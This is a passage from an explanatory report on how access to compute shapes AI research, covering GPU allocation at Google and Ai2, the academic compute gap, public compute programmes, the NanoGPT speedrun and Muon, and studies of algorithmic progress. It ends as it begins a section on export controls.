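*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) interprets the history differently, arguing that general methods that use computation have proved the most effective by a large margin over 70 years of AI research. Nielsen, a physicist, identifies these methods in notes on the essay as mainly search and learning. Sutton's examples include the chess program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 by searching through huge numbers of positions, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to build in human understanding of the game.

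Sutton's explanation is that computation keeps getting cheaper, while researchers plan as if the amount they have were fixed. Building in human knowledge helps within a single project, but soon afterwards there is enough compute for a general method to do better. On this view, neural networks succeeded on merit once GPUs arrived, because a method that keeps improving with more compute is a better method.

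Building human knowledge into a method helps most when compute is scarce, so a team that can afford only small tests may choose a method that will fall behind at full scale. The team also can't count on compute getting cheaper during its project, since the price of renting an H100 rose in 2026.

Sutton's and Hooker's arguments conflict less than they seem to. Sutton compares general methods with hand-built knowledge, and his essay gives little help in choosing between two learning methods that need different chips. Capsule networks, for example, also learn from data. The encyclopedia article *Bitter lesson* cites a review that found strong support for Sutton's view in 20 years of papers from a leading computer vision conference. But researchers could publish results only for methods they were able to run, so much the same pattern would appear if Hooker is right.

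A more direct test would compare two methods at several model sizes, with equal tuning, and measure the arithmetic and chip time each needs to reach the same loss. If the less popular method needs more arithmetic at every size and the gap isn't shrinking as models grow, it is probably worse. If it needs less arithmetic but more chip time, it is slower because the hardware runs it less efficiently. Better chips still might not help, because some methods have to move a lot of data, which is slow on any practical chip. Stronger evidence would come from new hardware or software that made the method run efficiently. If the method then outperformed the more popular one, Hooker's explanation would fit better than Sutton's. Hooker concedes that it is hard to know how an idea would have done on different hardware.

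A laboratory could also take a random sample of the ideas it had rejected and test them properly. If 2% of them were good, it would need to test about 150 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. Ten tuning runs per idea, at 83 GPU-hours each, would take about 125,000 GPU-hours in total and cost about $370,000. That is less than a sixth of the compute used for DataDecide. The tests would still miss ideas that work only in larger models, and ideas that run inefficiently on the laboratory's chips would need more time.

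## Who has compute, and what they work on

Even the companies with the most chips ration them among their own researchers. The people who set the shares and the rules for queuing jobs also decide which ideas get tested.

### How Google divides its chips

In the summer of 2025 Andrew Dai, then a researcher in Google's AI laboratory, photographed a board game and asked Gemini, the company's main AI model, who was winning. Neither Gemini nor its rivals could tell. Dai wanted to build a model that understood images better, but after talking to colleagues he concluded that he would never get enough compute for it at Google. He left and founded Elorian, a start-up that works on visual reasoning. *Inside the AI compute crunch driving Google researchers to quit*, a Bloomberg story from May 2026 carried by the Los Angeles Times, gives his account. Dai gave up before anyone had tested the idea, so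 it would not appear in a laboratory's review of its failed experiments.

Google used to leave more of these choices to individuals. At Google Brain, one of its two AI laboratories until 2023, each researcher received credits to spend on chips, whose price rose and fell with demand. Colleagues pooled their credits, and some used a teammate's share while that person slept or was on holiday. If four people each had credits for eight chips, one of them could run a test on 32 chips overnight without first persuading a manager that the idea was good.

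In 2023 Google merged Brain with DeepMind, which had a more top-down structure. The company still keeps a pool of chips for individual researchers, but Dai said that these are scarce whenever a large model is training. Researchers who want more tend to choose short-term questions whose answers might go into the next version of Gemini, because managers find those easier to justify. Tom McGrath, who left in 2023, said that some researchers at the top labs work on language models although they are more interested in other subjects. Working on language models brings them compute and promotion, and they may have no chips at all without it.

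Researchers can also lose compute they were counting on. According to Dai, a large training run in 2024 led Google to pause some research projects for about a quarter, and some people abandoned their work. The one-slot team in the earlier example finishes 27 tests in 90 days, which is roughly a quarter.

Google told Bloomberg that it has a "rigorous, ongoing process" for directing compute to its most important priorities and weighs customers' needs against long-term research. Sundar Pichai, CEO of its parent company, Alphabet, said leadership makes sure DeepMind has what it needs to build the best models. His statement is consistent with the researchers' complaints, which are about how much compute is left for everything else.

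Most of the people Bloomberg quotes now run start-ups, so they have a reason to present leaving as the right decision. But the Wall Street Journal story in Hindustan Times describes similar disputes among much more senior people. Google paid $2.7 billion in 2024 to bring Noam Shazeer back from his own company. Less than two years later, he told one of his teams that Google had cut the team's compute in favour of another project, and he left for OpenAI soon after. The story also reports, from unnamed sources, that co-founder Sergey Brin sometimes overrides the formal process to move compute to projects he thinks are important, and that Demis Hassabis, who ran DeepMind until August 2026, was frustrated by how little compute went to long-term research.

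OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have said less about how they divide compute among researchers. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a new team to study how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves, and promised the team 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by then, spread over four years. Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute.

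Even so, Gemini may well have been the best use of Google's chips. Ioannis Antonoglou, another former DeepMind researcher, left in 2024 because he thought reinforcement learning was the next frontier and was not sure Google would pursue it. Reinforcement learning did become a major part of training, but his case may not be typical, because reporters seldom interview people who left over an idea that failed.

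### What a scheduler decides

Managers set the broad priorities, but on a shared cluster a program called a scheduler picks the next job whenever chips become free. Its rules affect which ideas researchers can test, even if nobody intended that.

Suppose one team keeps submitting tests that need 8 GPUs while another waits to run a single test on 64. Distributed training usually needs all its GPUs at once (gang scheduling). Small tests can take every eight GPUs that come free, so the large test may never start. NVIDIA's *Ensuring Balanced GPU Allocation in Kubernetes Clusters with Time-Based Fairshare* gives a similar example of two teams with equal priority, and *Reducing Fragmentation and Starvation in GPU Clusters through Dynamic Multi-Objective Scheduling* (2025) warns that fixed scheduling rules raise this risk for large jobs. Researchers on such a cluster can try an idea on small models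 but may wait indefinitely to confirm it on a large one. If the largest job always goes first, small experiments stop while a big model trains.

Ai2, the laboratory behind DataDecide, has thousands of GPUs for about 150 researchers. At any moment, they want two to three times as many GPUs as the laboratory has. Ai2's *Impactful scheduling for GPU clusters*, from October 2026, explains how the laboratory's old scheduler failed under this demand and what replaced it.

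The old scheduler ranked jobs by priority, and users could protect a job from preemption (being stopped to make room for another job). Each team had a limit on protected GPUs but paid nothing for using them. Eventually, only HIGH-priority jobs ran. Researchers also could not start debugging jobs quickly enough to solve problems as they came up, so some kept idle jobs running on GPUs and connected to them when needed.

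Ai2 then gave important projects exclusive use of some GPUs, but teams are ready to run experiments at different times, so some GPUs sat idle while other teams waited. The new system allocates shares of GPU time instead of particular GPUs. Managers set each programme's share in advance, and programme leaders divide it among projects. PyTorchKR's *Ai2의 GPU 인프라 개선 사례* (2026), a Korean summary of the post, gives the example of a programme that gets 70% of the cluster and assigns half of that to a single project, which then has 35% of all GPU time however many jobs other projects submit.

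On a cluster of 1,000 GPUs, a 35% share is 252,000 GPU-hours over 30 days. That is enough for about 3,000 of the 83 GPU-hour runs, or 30 runs of the model ten times larger. A programme with 10% of the cluster could do about 870 small runs or only eight of the larger ones, so it could check far fewer of its ideas at scale.

Jobs without a budget can still run, but the scheduler may stop them at any time. A job with a budget is guaranteed a minimum time without interruption, after which the scheduler can give its GPUs to someone else. Ai2 calls this time-slicing. A job that holds GPUs without using them now uses up its owner's budget. Keeping eight GPUs idle for a day uses 192 GPU-hours, enough for two small training runs.

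In a 30-day trial of a new scheduling system, teams received 98% of the GPU time they had been promised, and the worst-served of 15 allocations received 90%. Nine in ten debugging jobs started within 30 seconds, whereas one in ten had waited two hours or more under the old system. Jobs occupied 98% of the available GPU time both before and after the change, so waits were shorter because the new system ran the same work in a different order. Shorter waits can let someone fixing a training script fit several more debugging cycles into a day.

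The new rules also made interactive sessions less convenient, because Ai2 now protects them for at most eight hours. Large jobs can still wait a long time when free GPUs are scattered in small groups, a problem Ai2 was still investigating. The trial measured how well the scheduler followed the budgets, so it cannot show whether managers funded the best research. Researchers with unpopular ideas still depend on a manager's judgement, or on spare GPU time that they may lose in the middle of a run.

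Runway, a company that trains video-generation models, also combines guaranteed shares with borrowing. Each team has a quota, other teams can use whatever part of it is idle, and the owner can take it back. *No Idle GPUs* (Kafonek and Dorsey, 2026) reports that GPU utilisation rose by more than 20 percentage points. Runway also lends its researchers the GPUs that serve customers during the day. Moving a server between the customer-serving and research clusters takes 20 to 60 minutes, according to Runway's *Borrowing the Night*, so these loans suit overnight runs better than quick debugging.

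### The hardware universities have

University researchers have far fewer chips. *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 50 academic AI researchers at 35 institutions in April 2024 about the compute available for one project. A typical respondent could use one to eight GPUs for days at a time. Of the respondents, 85% had no budget to rent cloud chips, and only 10% had access to H100s, then the newest generation. Some waited two to three days for GPUs, and longer before conference deadlines. On 41% of their institutions' clusters, researchers could not use several servers for one job. The team recruited through social media, Slack groups and word of mouth, so people annoyed about their hardware may have been more likely to answer.

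Khandelwal and colleagues then estimated how long training would take on such hardware. They timed a few training steps for each model on different GPUs, tried combinations of software techniques that save time or memory, and extrapolated from the fastest combination to a full run. The table gives their estimates, in days, for four sizes of Pythia, a family of open language models.

| Parameters | 4 RTX 3090s | 4 A6000s | 4 A100s | 8 H100s |
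|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 6 | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| 1 billion | 77 | 40 | 18 | 4 |
| 2.8 billion | 485 | 150 | 71 | 15 |
| 6.9 billion | 1,769 | 819 | 170 | 32 |

Pythia's developers trained the 1-billion-parameter model on 64 GPUs for three days, or 192 GPU-days. Four A100s could train it in 18 days, or 72 GPU-days. With default software settings, the same four GPUs would have needed 41 days, so a group that knows how to tune its software can run more than twice as many experiments. The paper's title refers to the choice between a machine with four H100s, which costs about $130,000 and would train this model in eight days, and one with two RTX 3090s, which costs about $4,000 and would take 108 days.

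These times are long because Pythia trained on about 300 billion tokens, 15 times as many as the small example run. At 40% utilisation, the small run would take about 270 hours on one A100, or nearly three days on four, which is close to the one-slot team's 72-hour run. With a two-day wait for GPUs before each test, there would be time for only 17 tests in 90 days. The model ten times larger would take most of a year on four A100s.

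More recent studies have found similar results. In *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined 5,889 papers on large general-purpose models that eight leading conferences accepted from 2022 to 2024, and surveyed 229 first authors. The median paper used four GPUs, and the median project took 123 days. Four A100s running continuously for that long could complete about 44 of the small runs, if no time were lost to debugging or failed jobs.

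By 2025 the GPUs were faster, but most papers still used few of them. Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, extracted GPU details from papers at three leading language-processing conferences. Among papers that reported enough to calculate it, the median combined peak speed of a paper's GPUs rose nearly 14-fold between 2020 and 2025, to 1.2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, which equals four A100s. Of the 2025 papers that gave a number of GPUs, only 11.7% used nine or more. The 40,000 H100s at the low end of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4.5 have roughly 30,000 times the median paper's peak speed.

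Papers probably understate how much compute researchers use. Fewer than 17% of the papers Hao and colleagues examined gave the number of GPUs used. They also compared 140 papers with survey answers from the papers' authors and found that 46% of these authors had used more GPUs than they reported, often for experiments they left out of the paper.

### How research topics differ

*The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) found that academic laboratories' share of large-scale machine-learning models fell from around 65% in the early 2010s to about 10% by the early 2020s. The paper used a list of 650 notable models and counted a model as large-scale if it was in the top quarter for compute at the time. Of the 23 models with over a billion parameters released in 2022, companies alone developed 16 and universities alone developed one. *Who Gets to Do Computing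 Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) reports that Epoch AI found no notable models from universities in 2024.

Universities have kept publishing on these models. In Hao and colleagues' collection, 4,851 papers had a senior author from academia and 1,425 had one from industry. But only 13% of the papers in the collection dealt with pre-training, the first and usually most expensive stage of training. Another 36% adapted or analysed models that somebody else had trained, and 49% looked at how to use finished models. The pre-training studies used significantly more GPUs than the others.

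Chen and colleagues found a similar division among topics. Papers on AI agents, models for writing code and language modelling reported the most powerful hardware. Papers on syntax, sentiment analysis and the structure of conversations generally reported less powerful hardware.

By releasing a model, a company can quickly change what researchers with little compute work on. Google published the language model BERT in 2018, and anyone could download it without paying for its training. Besiroglu and colleagues found that the number of papers using or studying BERT-type models at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, more than tripled between 2019 and 2021, to 65. Researchers with little compute could examine what BERT had learned or adapt it to new tasks, but they could not easily test how a different architecture or data mix would have changed it, because that required training it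 again.

### Whether scarcity causes the difference

Besiroglu and colleagues studied 1.2 million papers from 2012 to 2021 in 25 fields of machine learning. The share of papers written only by academics fell by 1.7% where the use of terms such as "GPU" and "large-scale" in abstracts rose by 10%, and by 2.8% in language modelling. This fits the idea that academics leave a field when it becomes too expensive, but companies may also have moved into those fields because they saw products they could build. Counting words in abstracts is a rough way to measure compute.

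Ahmed and Wahed (2020), in *The De-democratization of AI*, tried to establish the cause from timing. They treated deep learning's success in 2012, the year of AlexNet, as a surprise that made compute more valuable. This is useful evidence because few institutions could have prepared for it. In 171,394 papers from 57 conferences, large technology companies and universities ranked in the world's top 50 increased their participation after that year. But deep learning also made large private datasets and people with rare skills more valuable, and companies could better afford both. Ahmed and Wahed used text analysis to argue that compute drove the gap between large companies and lower-ranked universities, but data and skills, as well as compute, may affect which subjects a company's papers cover.

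Preference could also explain part of the pattern. Besiroglu and colleagues suggest that academics value new scientific insight, while a company can profit from a small improvement in a well-explored area. Yet most academics in Khandelwal and colleagues' survey said they would run more compute-intensive experiments if they had the hardware. Only 17% ran pre-training experiments, all with models below 1 billion parameters.

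Google's pause in 2024 is closer to a direct test. People with projects under way lost their compute for reasons unrelated to the quality of those projects, and some gave up. Their employer, salaries and skills had not changed, so the case avoids most of the problems of comparing companies with universities. However, the account is only one former employee's recollection, with no count of the projects lost.

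Hao and colleagues did not find a clear difference in GPU use between academic and industrial papers, but Besiroglu and colleagues reported that teams with industry authors used hardware five times as powerful. This may be partly because Hao and colleagues assigned each paper to its senior author's institution, so a paper with industry coauthors counted as academic if its senior author was a professor. Few papers reported their GPUs, and companies' largest experiments often don't appear in papers.

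### Small companies

A start-up may give a researcher more freedom than Google did, if it raises enough money. Anna Goldie left DeepMind to co-found Ricursive Intelligence and raised $335 million. She told Bloomberg that the company had as much compute as Google had offered her to stay, and that she no longer needed permission from "like 10 layers above me". Dai said that paying for a year of compute gave him a certainty he had lacked at Google.

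Founders with less money have a harder time renting GPUs. According to the Wall Street Journal story, a company backed by the investor Y Combinator needed 120 GPUs for two months in 2025 and could not find a suitable contract. That is about 173,000 GPU-hours, or about $510,000 at $2.95 per GPU-hour. Cloud providers that insist on multiyear contracts sometimes also ask start-ups to find a guarantor. Y Combinator responded by setting up a cluster, opened in July 2026, for its own companies. Other investors now reserve chips and rent them to the start-ups they fund.

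This gives investors a role like the one managers have at Google or Ai2. A founder still has to convince someone that an idea deserves compute, but can try many investors, and one may like an idea that others rejected. Signed agreements can also fail. Arcee, a start-up that develops open models, lost a deal for money and compute when its partner's data centre was delayed.

### Public compute

Governments have tried to narrow the gap by giving researchers time on shared machines. In the United States, the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) began as a pilot and supported about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years, according to Allen and Taufer. In September 2026 the National Science Foundation (NSF) awarded $35 million for a centre to run a permanent version. An older NSF programme, ACCESS, approves small allocations quickly and awards larger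 ones after a competitive review. Its current funding ends in 2027.

The number of teams doesn't show how much compute each of them received. For European facilities, the number of chips sets an upper limit on the compute available. Isambard-AI, the largest machine in the UK's AI Research Resource, opened in Bristol in 2025 with 5,448 Nvidia chips of the H100 generation. Running them all for a year would provide about 48 million GPU-hours, a little over half the low estimate for training GPT-4.5 once. JUPITER, a European supercomputer in Germany, has about 24,000 chips of the same type and could provide up to 210 million GPU-hours a year, but it also serves fields such as climate research and physics. One Swiss respondent told Khandelwal and colleagues about plans for 10,000 H100s for the country's universities, which could provide up to 88 million GPU-hours a year.

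If 900 teams shared a year of Isambard-AI equally, each would get about 53,000 GPU-hours. That is enough for more than 600 small training runs, far more than four GPUs can do in a project, but only six runs of the model ten times larger. A public programme of this size can let many groups do careful small-scale research or let a few train large models, but not both at once.

Applicants with good support tend to benefit most. Researchers at R1 universities, the most research-active category in the US, made up about 71% of the users of NSF's shared machines between 2014 and 2023 and used roughly three quarters of the computing time. Allen and Taufer point out that applications take time, and that staff at smaller institutions often write them without administrative help while teaching more. Ordinary NSF grants have also become harder to win. The success rate fell from 26% to 19% in the 2025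 financial year, so a typical researcher would now need about five proposals to win one grant, instead of about four.

User counts don't show whether public compute led to research that would not have happened otherwise. A study could test this by comparing the topics, model sizes and results of applicants who barely qualified for an allocation with those of applicants who barely missed it, over several years. The two groups should be otherwise similar. Oversubscribed programmes could also choose among equally good proposals by lottery, which would make the comparison even fairer.

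Besiroglu and colleagues would give priority to work that companies have little reason to fund, such as independent scrutiny of large models, safety research and risky ideas from outside the mainstream. This would make the most of a small budget if such work is actually chosen. But Allen and Taufer worry that national priorities already push universities to hire and build in the same few areas, and an AI compute programme could add to that pressure.

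### Important work without a large cluster

Chen and colleagues' results are somewhat encouraging for people with few GPUs. Each year from 2020 to 2023, the fifth of papers with the most powerful hardware had 84% to 90% of the reported GPU capability, but only 27% to 32% of citations and 20% to 33% of awards. On average, a paper in that fifth still received about 1.5 to 1.9 times as many citations as one from the other four fifths. After adjusting for topic, year and conference, a tenfold increase in capability was associated with a rise of only 3.5 percentage points in citation rank.

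The comparison probably understates the advantage of having more compute. Chen and colleagues compared papers within the same topic, so they would miss the effect on a researcher who wanted to study language modelling but chose syntax because it needed less compute. They also had to leave out papers that did not report their hardware, and ideas that nobody had the compute to test never became papers. Citations measure attention from other researchers, which may differ from a paper's effect on later AI systems.

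Some contributions need little compute because researchers can show their benefit at small scale. FlashAttention, which Dao and colleagues developed mainly at Stanford University in 2022, calculates the same attention as earlier programs but moves less data in and out of the GPU's main memory. A researcher can confirm on one GPU that it produces the same result faster. Khandelwal and colleagues used it to speed up training for academics, and developers of large models use it too. Mathematical proofs, new benchmarks and studies of how an open model works can also matter without a large training run.

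Academics have good reason to want controlled comparisons, but these are harder on a small budget. Khandelwal and colleagues give the example of CLIP, a 2021 model that connects images with text. Researchers at first attributed its success to its contrastive loss, which rewards the model for matching each image with its own caption. More careful experiments in 2023 showed that the loss deserved less credit. Khandelwal and colleagues argue that universities are the ideal place for such experiments, although a team at Google ran the 2023 ones.

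Small groups can partly make up for having little compute by reusing experiments that others have paid for. Ai2 released the models from DataDecide, so a researcher with one GPU can now test a new way of predicting which data is best by running those models instead of training new ones. This works only for the data collections and model sizes that Ai2 chose.

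## Evidence that cheaper experiments speed up progress, and its limits

Cheaper tests presumably speed up progress. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) assumes, as is usual, that researchers with more compute can run more experiments. But the effect on progress is hard to measure because the companies with the most compute also have the most researchers, data and money. The best available evidence comes from cases where tests were very cheap or their cost changed for outside reasons, and from records of what past advances cost to develop.

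### The NanoGPT speedrun

*Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, 2024) is a public contest to find the fastest way to train a small language model on eight H100s. Each run must reach a loss of 3.28 on FineWeb, a collection of web text. The contest started from a program that took 45 minutes to train a model with 124 million parameters. Contestants may change almost anything, including the architecture, optimiser and batch size, but not the stream of training text. Because results vary between runs, each entry needs enough repeats to show, at the 1% significance level, that its average loss meets the target.

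METR (2026), a research organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, counted 77 records by 36 contributors up to March 2026, when the best time was 1.43 minutes. METR later counted 82 records and found a 33-fold speed-up (The Decoder, *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become*), which implies a time just under 1.4 minutes.

The first version used 6 GPU-hours per run, or about $18 at $2.95 per GPU-hour. A 1.43-minute run uses 0.19 GPU-hours and costs about 56 cents, so a contestant could do about 435 of them for the price of one 83 GPU-hour run. A full test takes longer than the record time, which excludes compiling the program. In early 2025, the first compilation took about five minutes, longer than the training.

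Five of the first dozen records show where the early gains came from:

| Change | Minutes before | Minutes after | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better learning rate and a newer way of encoding token positions | 45 | 31.4 | 1.43 |
| The Muon optimiser | 31.4 | 24.9 | 1.26 |
| Several updates to the architecture | 22.3 | 15.2 | 1.47 |
| Extra connections between layers, and other changes | 10.8 | 8.2 | 1.32 |
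| FlexAttention, a new software tool for attention | 7.2 | 5.03 | 1.43 |

Later gains were much smaller. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* lists 16 changes from 2025 that each saved half a second to four seconds. Contestants can confirm such small gains only because repeating a run takes little compute.

Most of the progress came from ideas that already existed. In METR's classification, techniques taken directly from papers or software libraries sped up the run 6.7-fold, adaptations of existing ideas 3.0-fold, and ideas invented for the speedrun 1.6-fold. Changes that METR rated as shallow or moderate account for a 21-fold speed-up, and deeper ideas for the remaining factor of about 1.5. These ratings are one researcher's judgement, made with help from an AI model. If they are roughly right, the contest mainly shows how quickly people can combine known methods when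 tests are cheap, and other people had already paid to develop many of those methods.

Improvement also slowed as the test got cheaper. The first 20 records cut the time from 45 to 2.99 minutes in less than eight months, a speed gain of about 43% a month. The next 57 cut it to 1.43 minutes in 14 months, or about 5% a month. Contestants had used up the easiest improvements, and cheaper tests did not make up for that. Without a similar contest that had a more expensive test, nobody can tell how much slower progress would have been if testing had cost more.

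Compute is now a small part of the cost of a new record. METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and had an AI model estimate the work behind each record. Both methods gave about 16 hours of human work per 1% gain, worth about $2,500 at METR's assumed wage, though METR considers the figure very uncertain. The same money would pay for more than 4,000 runs at the March 2026 speed. The contributors said most of their time went into ideas that failed. Making runs even cheaper would therefore help little unless it also saved human work.

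### Muon's path to large models

The speedrun's best-known contribution is Muon, the optimiser used in its third record. Bernstein and Newhouse had worked out much of the theory, and Jordan's group began experimenting with it after Bernstein sent Jordan a draft of their paper. The group found many of Muon's settings on a test that needed even less compute, a contest to train an image classifier as fast as possible.

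Muon changes how training updates the tables of numbers, or matrices, inside a network. An ordinary update is usually much stronger in some directions than in others, so a few directions get most of the change. Muon makes the update about equally strong in all of them. Calculating this exactly would be too slow, so Muon scales the update down and then repeats an approximation five times. Each repeat changes the strength s of every direction as follows:

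New s = 3.4445 × s − 4.7750 × s³ + 2.0315 × s⁵

A direction that starts with a strength of 0.1 goes through 0.34, 0.99, 0.71 and 1.11, and ends at 0.71. One that starts ten times weaker, at 0.01, ends at 0.70. The final strengths are only approximately equal, but Jordan's group found that exact equality hardly mattered. The calculation uses only matrix multiplications, which GPUs do very fast, so it added less than 2% to training time. In the speedrun, Muon needed about a third less text than Adam to reach the same loss.

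METR notes that two large Chinese models, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Z.ai's GLM-4.5, later used Muon. Moonshot had to modify the speedrun version. In early 2025 the company reported that weights grew too large during long training runs, and Muon lost much of its advantage over AdamW. Moonshot added weight decay and adjusted the size of each matrix's update based on the matrix's shape. With these changes, it reported that Muon needed only about half the compute of AdamW to reach the same loss.

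When Moonshot scaled up further, the scores that attention uses to compare tokens also grew so large that training could become unstable. For Kimi K2, released in July 2025, Moonshot added a step that shrinks the relevant weights whenever a score passes a limit. The model has a trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active for each token, and was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. By the usual formula, that took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 400,000 times as much as the speedrun's original 45-minute run.

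Muon is good evidence that a very cheap test can find an idea that matters at large scale. It is weaker evidence about how often this happens, since people remember Muon because it worked. The size of its advantage is also disputed. In the fair comparison described earlier, Wen and colleagues found a much smaller advantage over AdamW than Moonshot did.

Other speedrun gains transferred less well or not at all. Jordan's group scaled the October 2024 version up to 1.5 billion parameters and matched an older model of that size on a common-sense benchmark for $233 instead of $576, cutting the cost by a factor of 2.5. On the small model, the same version was 3.4 to 3.8 times as fast as the original program. The two comparisons use different measures, but they suggest that part of the gain disappeared at only 12 times the size.

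Jordan agrees that some methods probably won't scale, especially those that impose extra structure on the network. One example is logit softcapping, which limits the raw scores a model gives possible next tokens. Lowering the cap from 30 to 15 helped cut about ten seconds from the speedrun in January 2025. QK-norm, which rescales the numbers that attention compares, did not suit Kimi K2 because that model's form of attention never fully calculates some of those numbers when it serves users. Many other large models use QK-norm, so whether a speedrun gain transfers can depend on the rest of the design as well as on size.

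The contest's rules also leave out improvements to training data. In January 2025 one contestant used a new way of splitting text into tokens to reach 2.77 minutes, faster than the official record. The rules excluded the entry because it changed the training tokens.

### How much compute past advances needed

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) traced 36 innovations used to train two large models, Llama 3 from Meta and DeepSeek-V3 from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, back to the papers that introduced them. For each innovation, he added up the compute for all the experiments described in the paper and recorded the combined speed of the chips used.

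The table compares some of his estimates with the 83 GPU-hour run from earlier sections, which takes 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

| Innovation | FLOP in the original paper | Equivalent 83 GPU-hour runs |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 0.15 |
| Transformer | 4.0 × 10¹⁹ | 0.3 |
| FlashAttention | 6.2 × 10²⁰ | 5 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling laws | 1.1 × 10²³ | 875 |
| Multi-head latent attention | 1.6 × 10²³ | 1,300 |
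| Multi-token prediction | 3.9 × 10²³ | 3,200 |

The experiments in the transformer paper ran on a single machine with eight GPUs and took a third as much compute as the small example run. By contrast, the experiments for DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention, which compresses what a model stores about earlier tokens, would take about 108,000 H100-hours at 40% utilisation, or about $320,000.

Barnett then asked which innovations would have been possible under a limit on compute. About half used less total compute than it took to train GPT-2, a 2019 language model, and about half used no more computing speed than eight H100s provide. The two limits affect different kinds of work. Nine of the 36 innovations needed almost no total compute, mostly because they perform the same calculation more efficiently, so a short test is enough to check them. But several of the nine spread training over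 many chips, so researchers needed a large cluster to test them. One used the equivalent of about 480 H100s.

He concludes that limits on compute alone would probably not slow algorithmic progress dramatically. His data support the narrower claim that researchers could carry out the published experiments for many important innovations with little compute, but the papers usually leave out failed ideas and early trials. If only one idea in 50 worked, and testing each took as much compute as the transformer paper, the whole search would take 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, about as much as training GPT-2. In reality, the failed experiments are spread across many groups, so no single group needs enough compute for the whole search.

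Barnett also counted only the paper that introduced each idea. Later work, often by other groups, showed which ideas held up in larger models, and Meta and DeepSeek could choose among them. But researchers with plenty of compute may have used more than they needed. With less, they could have run smaller experiments or stopped weak ones earlier.

The past may also be a poor guide, because new ideas are taking more compute to develop. Among innovations that needed more than a negligible amount, the total compute needed to develop one grew about 2.5-fold a year (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 3.4). Computing speed per dollar grew only about 1.3-fold a year, so cheaper chips explain little of the increase. If the trend continued, a typical innovation in 2028 would take about 10²⁴ FLOP, more than twice as much as any of the innovations studied.

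### Gains that appear only at large scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) are more pessimistic about limits on compute. They set out to explain an earlier estimate that better algorithms had made language-model training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed newer components from small transformers and measured how much extra compute the models needed to reach the same loss.

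Few changes gave even a twofold gain, and several gave much less. Multiplying all the separate gains would give a factor of 21.7. This includes the gain from switching to transformers from LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time. When the team made the changes together, it measured a gain of only a factor of 7.9. Including other researchers' estimates for improvements the team had not tested, such as better data, brought the total to about 76, far below 22,000.

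The team then looked for gains that grow with compute. It trained transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of similar size. To reach a fairly easy target loss, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer. For a harder target, it needed 29 times as much. A difference in scaling exponents would explain this. If a is the exponent for the transformer and b the smaller one for the LSTM, and both have the same loss floor, then:

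Saving in compute ∝ C^(1 − b ÷ a)

C is the compute used for the LSTM. If b were 80% of a, the transformer's advantage would grow in proportion to C^0.2, so 100,000 times as much compute would make the advantage ten times as large.

Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a notable model in 2023. At that scale, switching from LSTMs to early transformers reduces the compute needed by a factor of 352. Hoffmann and colleagues' correction to the balance between parameters and text reduces it by a further factor of 3.7, and all the other changes together reduce it by another 2.6. The combined reduction is about 3,360-fold. The first two changes account for 88% of it, measured on a logarithmic scale so that the shares add up.

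The estimate relies on a long extrapolation, since the team's largest transformer would take about 10¹⁷ FLOP to train on 20 tokens per parameter, roughly 100,000 times less than the scale in question. A small error in the exponents would change the factor of 352 a lot, although when the team varied the difference between the exponents by 25%, the two large changes still explained most of the total. Far fewer researchers have studied how to scale LSTMs than transformers, so better settings for LSTMs might also narrow the gap. It is also unclear how many developers followed the advice that Hoffmann and colleagues corrected.

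*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), the study behind the estimate of 22,000, fitted formulas to published results for many models and concluded that any change in the exponents was probably small. But published models grew larger over time, which makes it hard to separate the effects of better algorithms from those of greater scale. Gundlach and colleagues avoided that problem by training both kinds of network themselves, though only at small sizes.

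In *measuring the dark energy of ai progress*, one of the team uses the speedrun's records to measure how much the compute needed to train a fixed small model has fallen. METR cites two such analyses, which estimate that compute efficiency has improved by about 1.6 to 1.7 times a year since 2019. The estimate of 22,000 implies about 2.8 times a year in an earlier period, across models of many sizes. The slower improvement on a small model is consistent with the idea that many gains depend on scale, but the periods and methods differ too much to prove it.

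Barnett measures how much compute it took to develop an idea, while Gundlach and colleagues measure how much compute it takes to benefit from it. The transformer shows why these amounts can differ so much. Its inventors used 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in their published experiments, but it saves hundreds of times that much compute in a large model. Small tests would have shown that it was better than an LSTM, but not how much its advantage would grow with scale.

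Hoffmann and colleagues' correction was harder to find with small experiments, because the two recipes were about equally efficient at the sizes Kaplan and colleagues had tested and diverged only in larger models. The experiments behind the correction took more than 2,000 times as much compute as those in the transformer paper. Some ideas could even look worse in a small test and better in a large one, as with the crossing loss curves described earlier.

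A limit on experiments would therefore have different effects from a limit on all training. Researchers with only small clusters could still have invented the transformer, and companies that could train large models could have used its full advantage. If nobody could have trained large models, the transformer would have brought a much smaller gain. Gundlach and colleagues argue that a shortage of compute could substantially slow progress because such inventions would bring smaller gains and the value of some ideas would go unnoticed.

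### Chinese laboratories under export controls

Barnett also suggests that American export controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival countries, because laboratories there already have enough chips for the kinds of experiments he catalogued. In October 2022 the United States stopped Nvidia from selling its best AI chips to China. Nvidia then sold Chinese customers the H800, which has slower links between chips, until a new rule banned it a year later. Because a government imposed the limit and the laboratories didn't choose it, it looks like a natural experiment.

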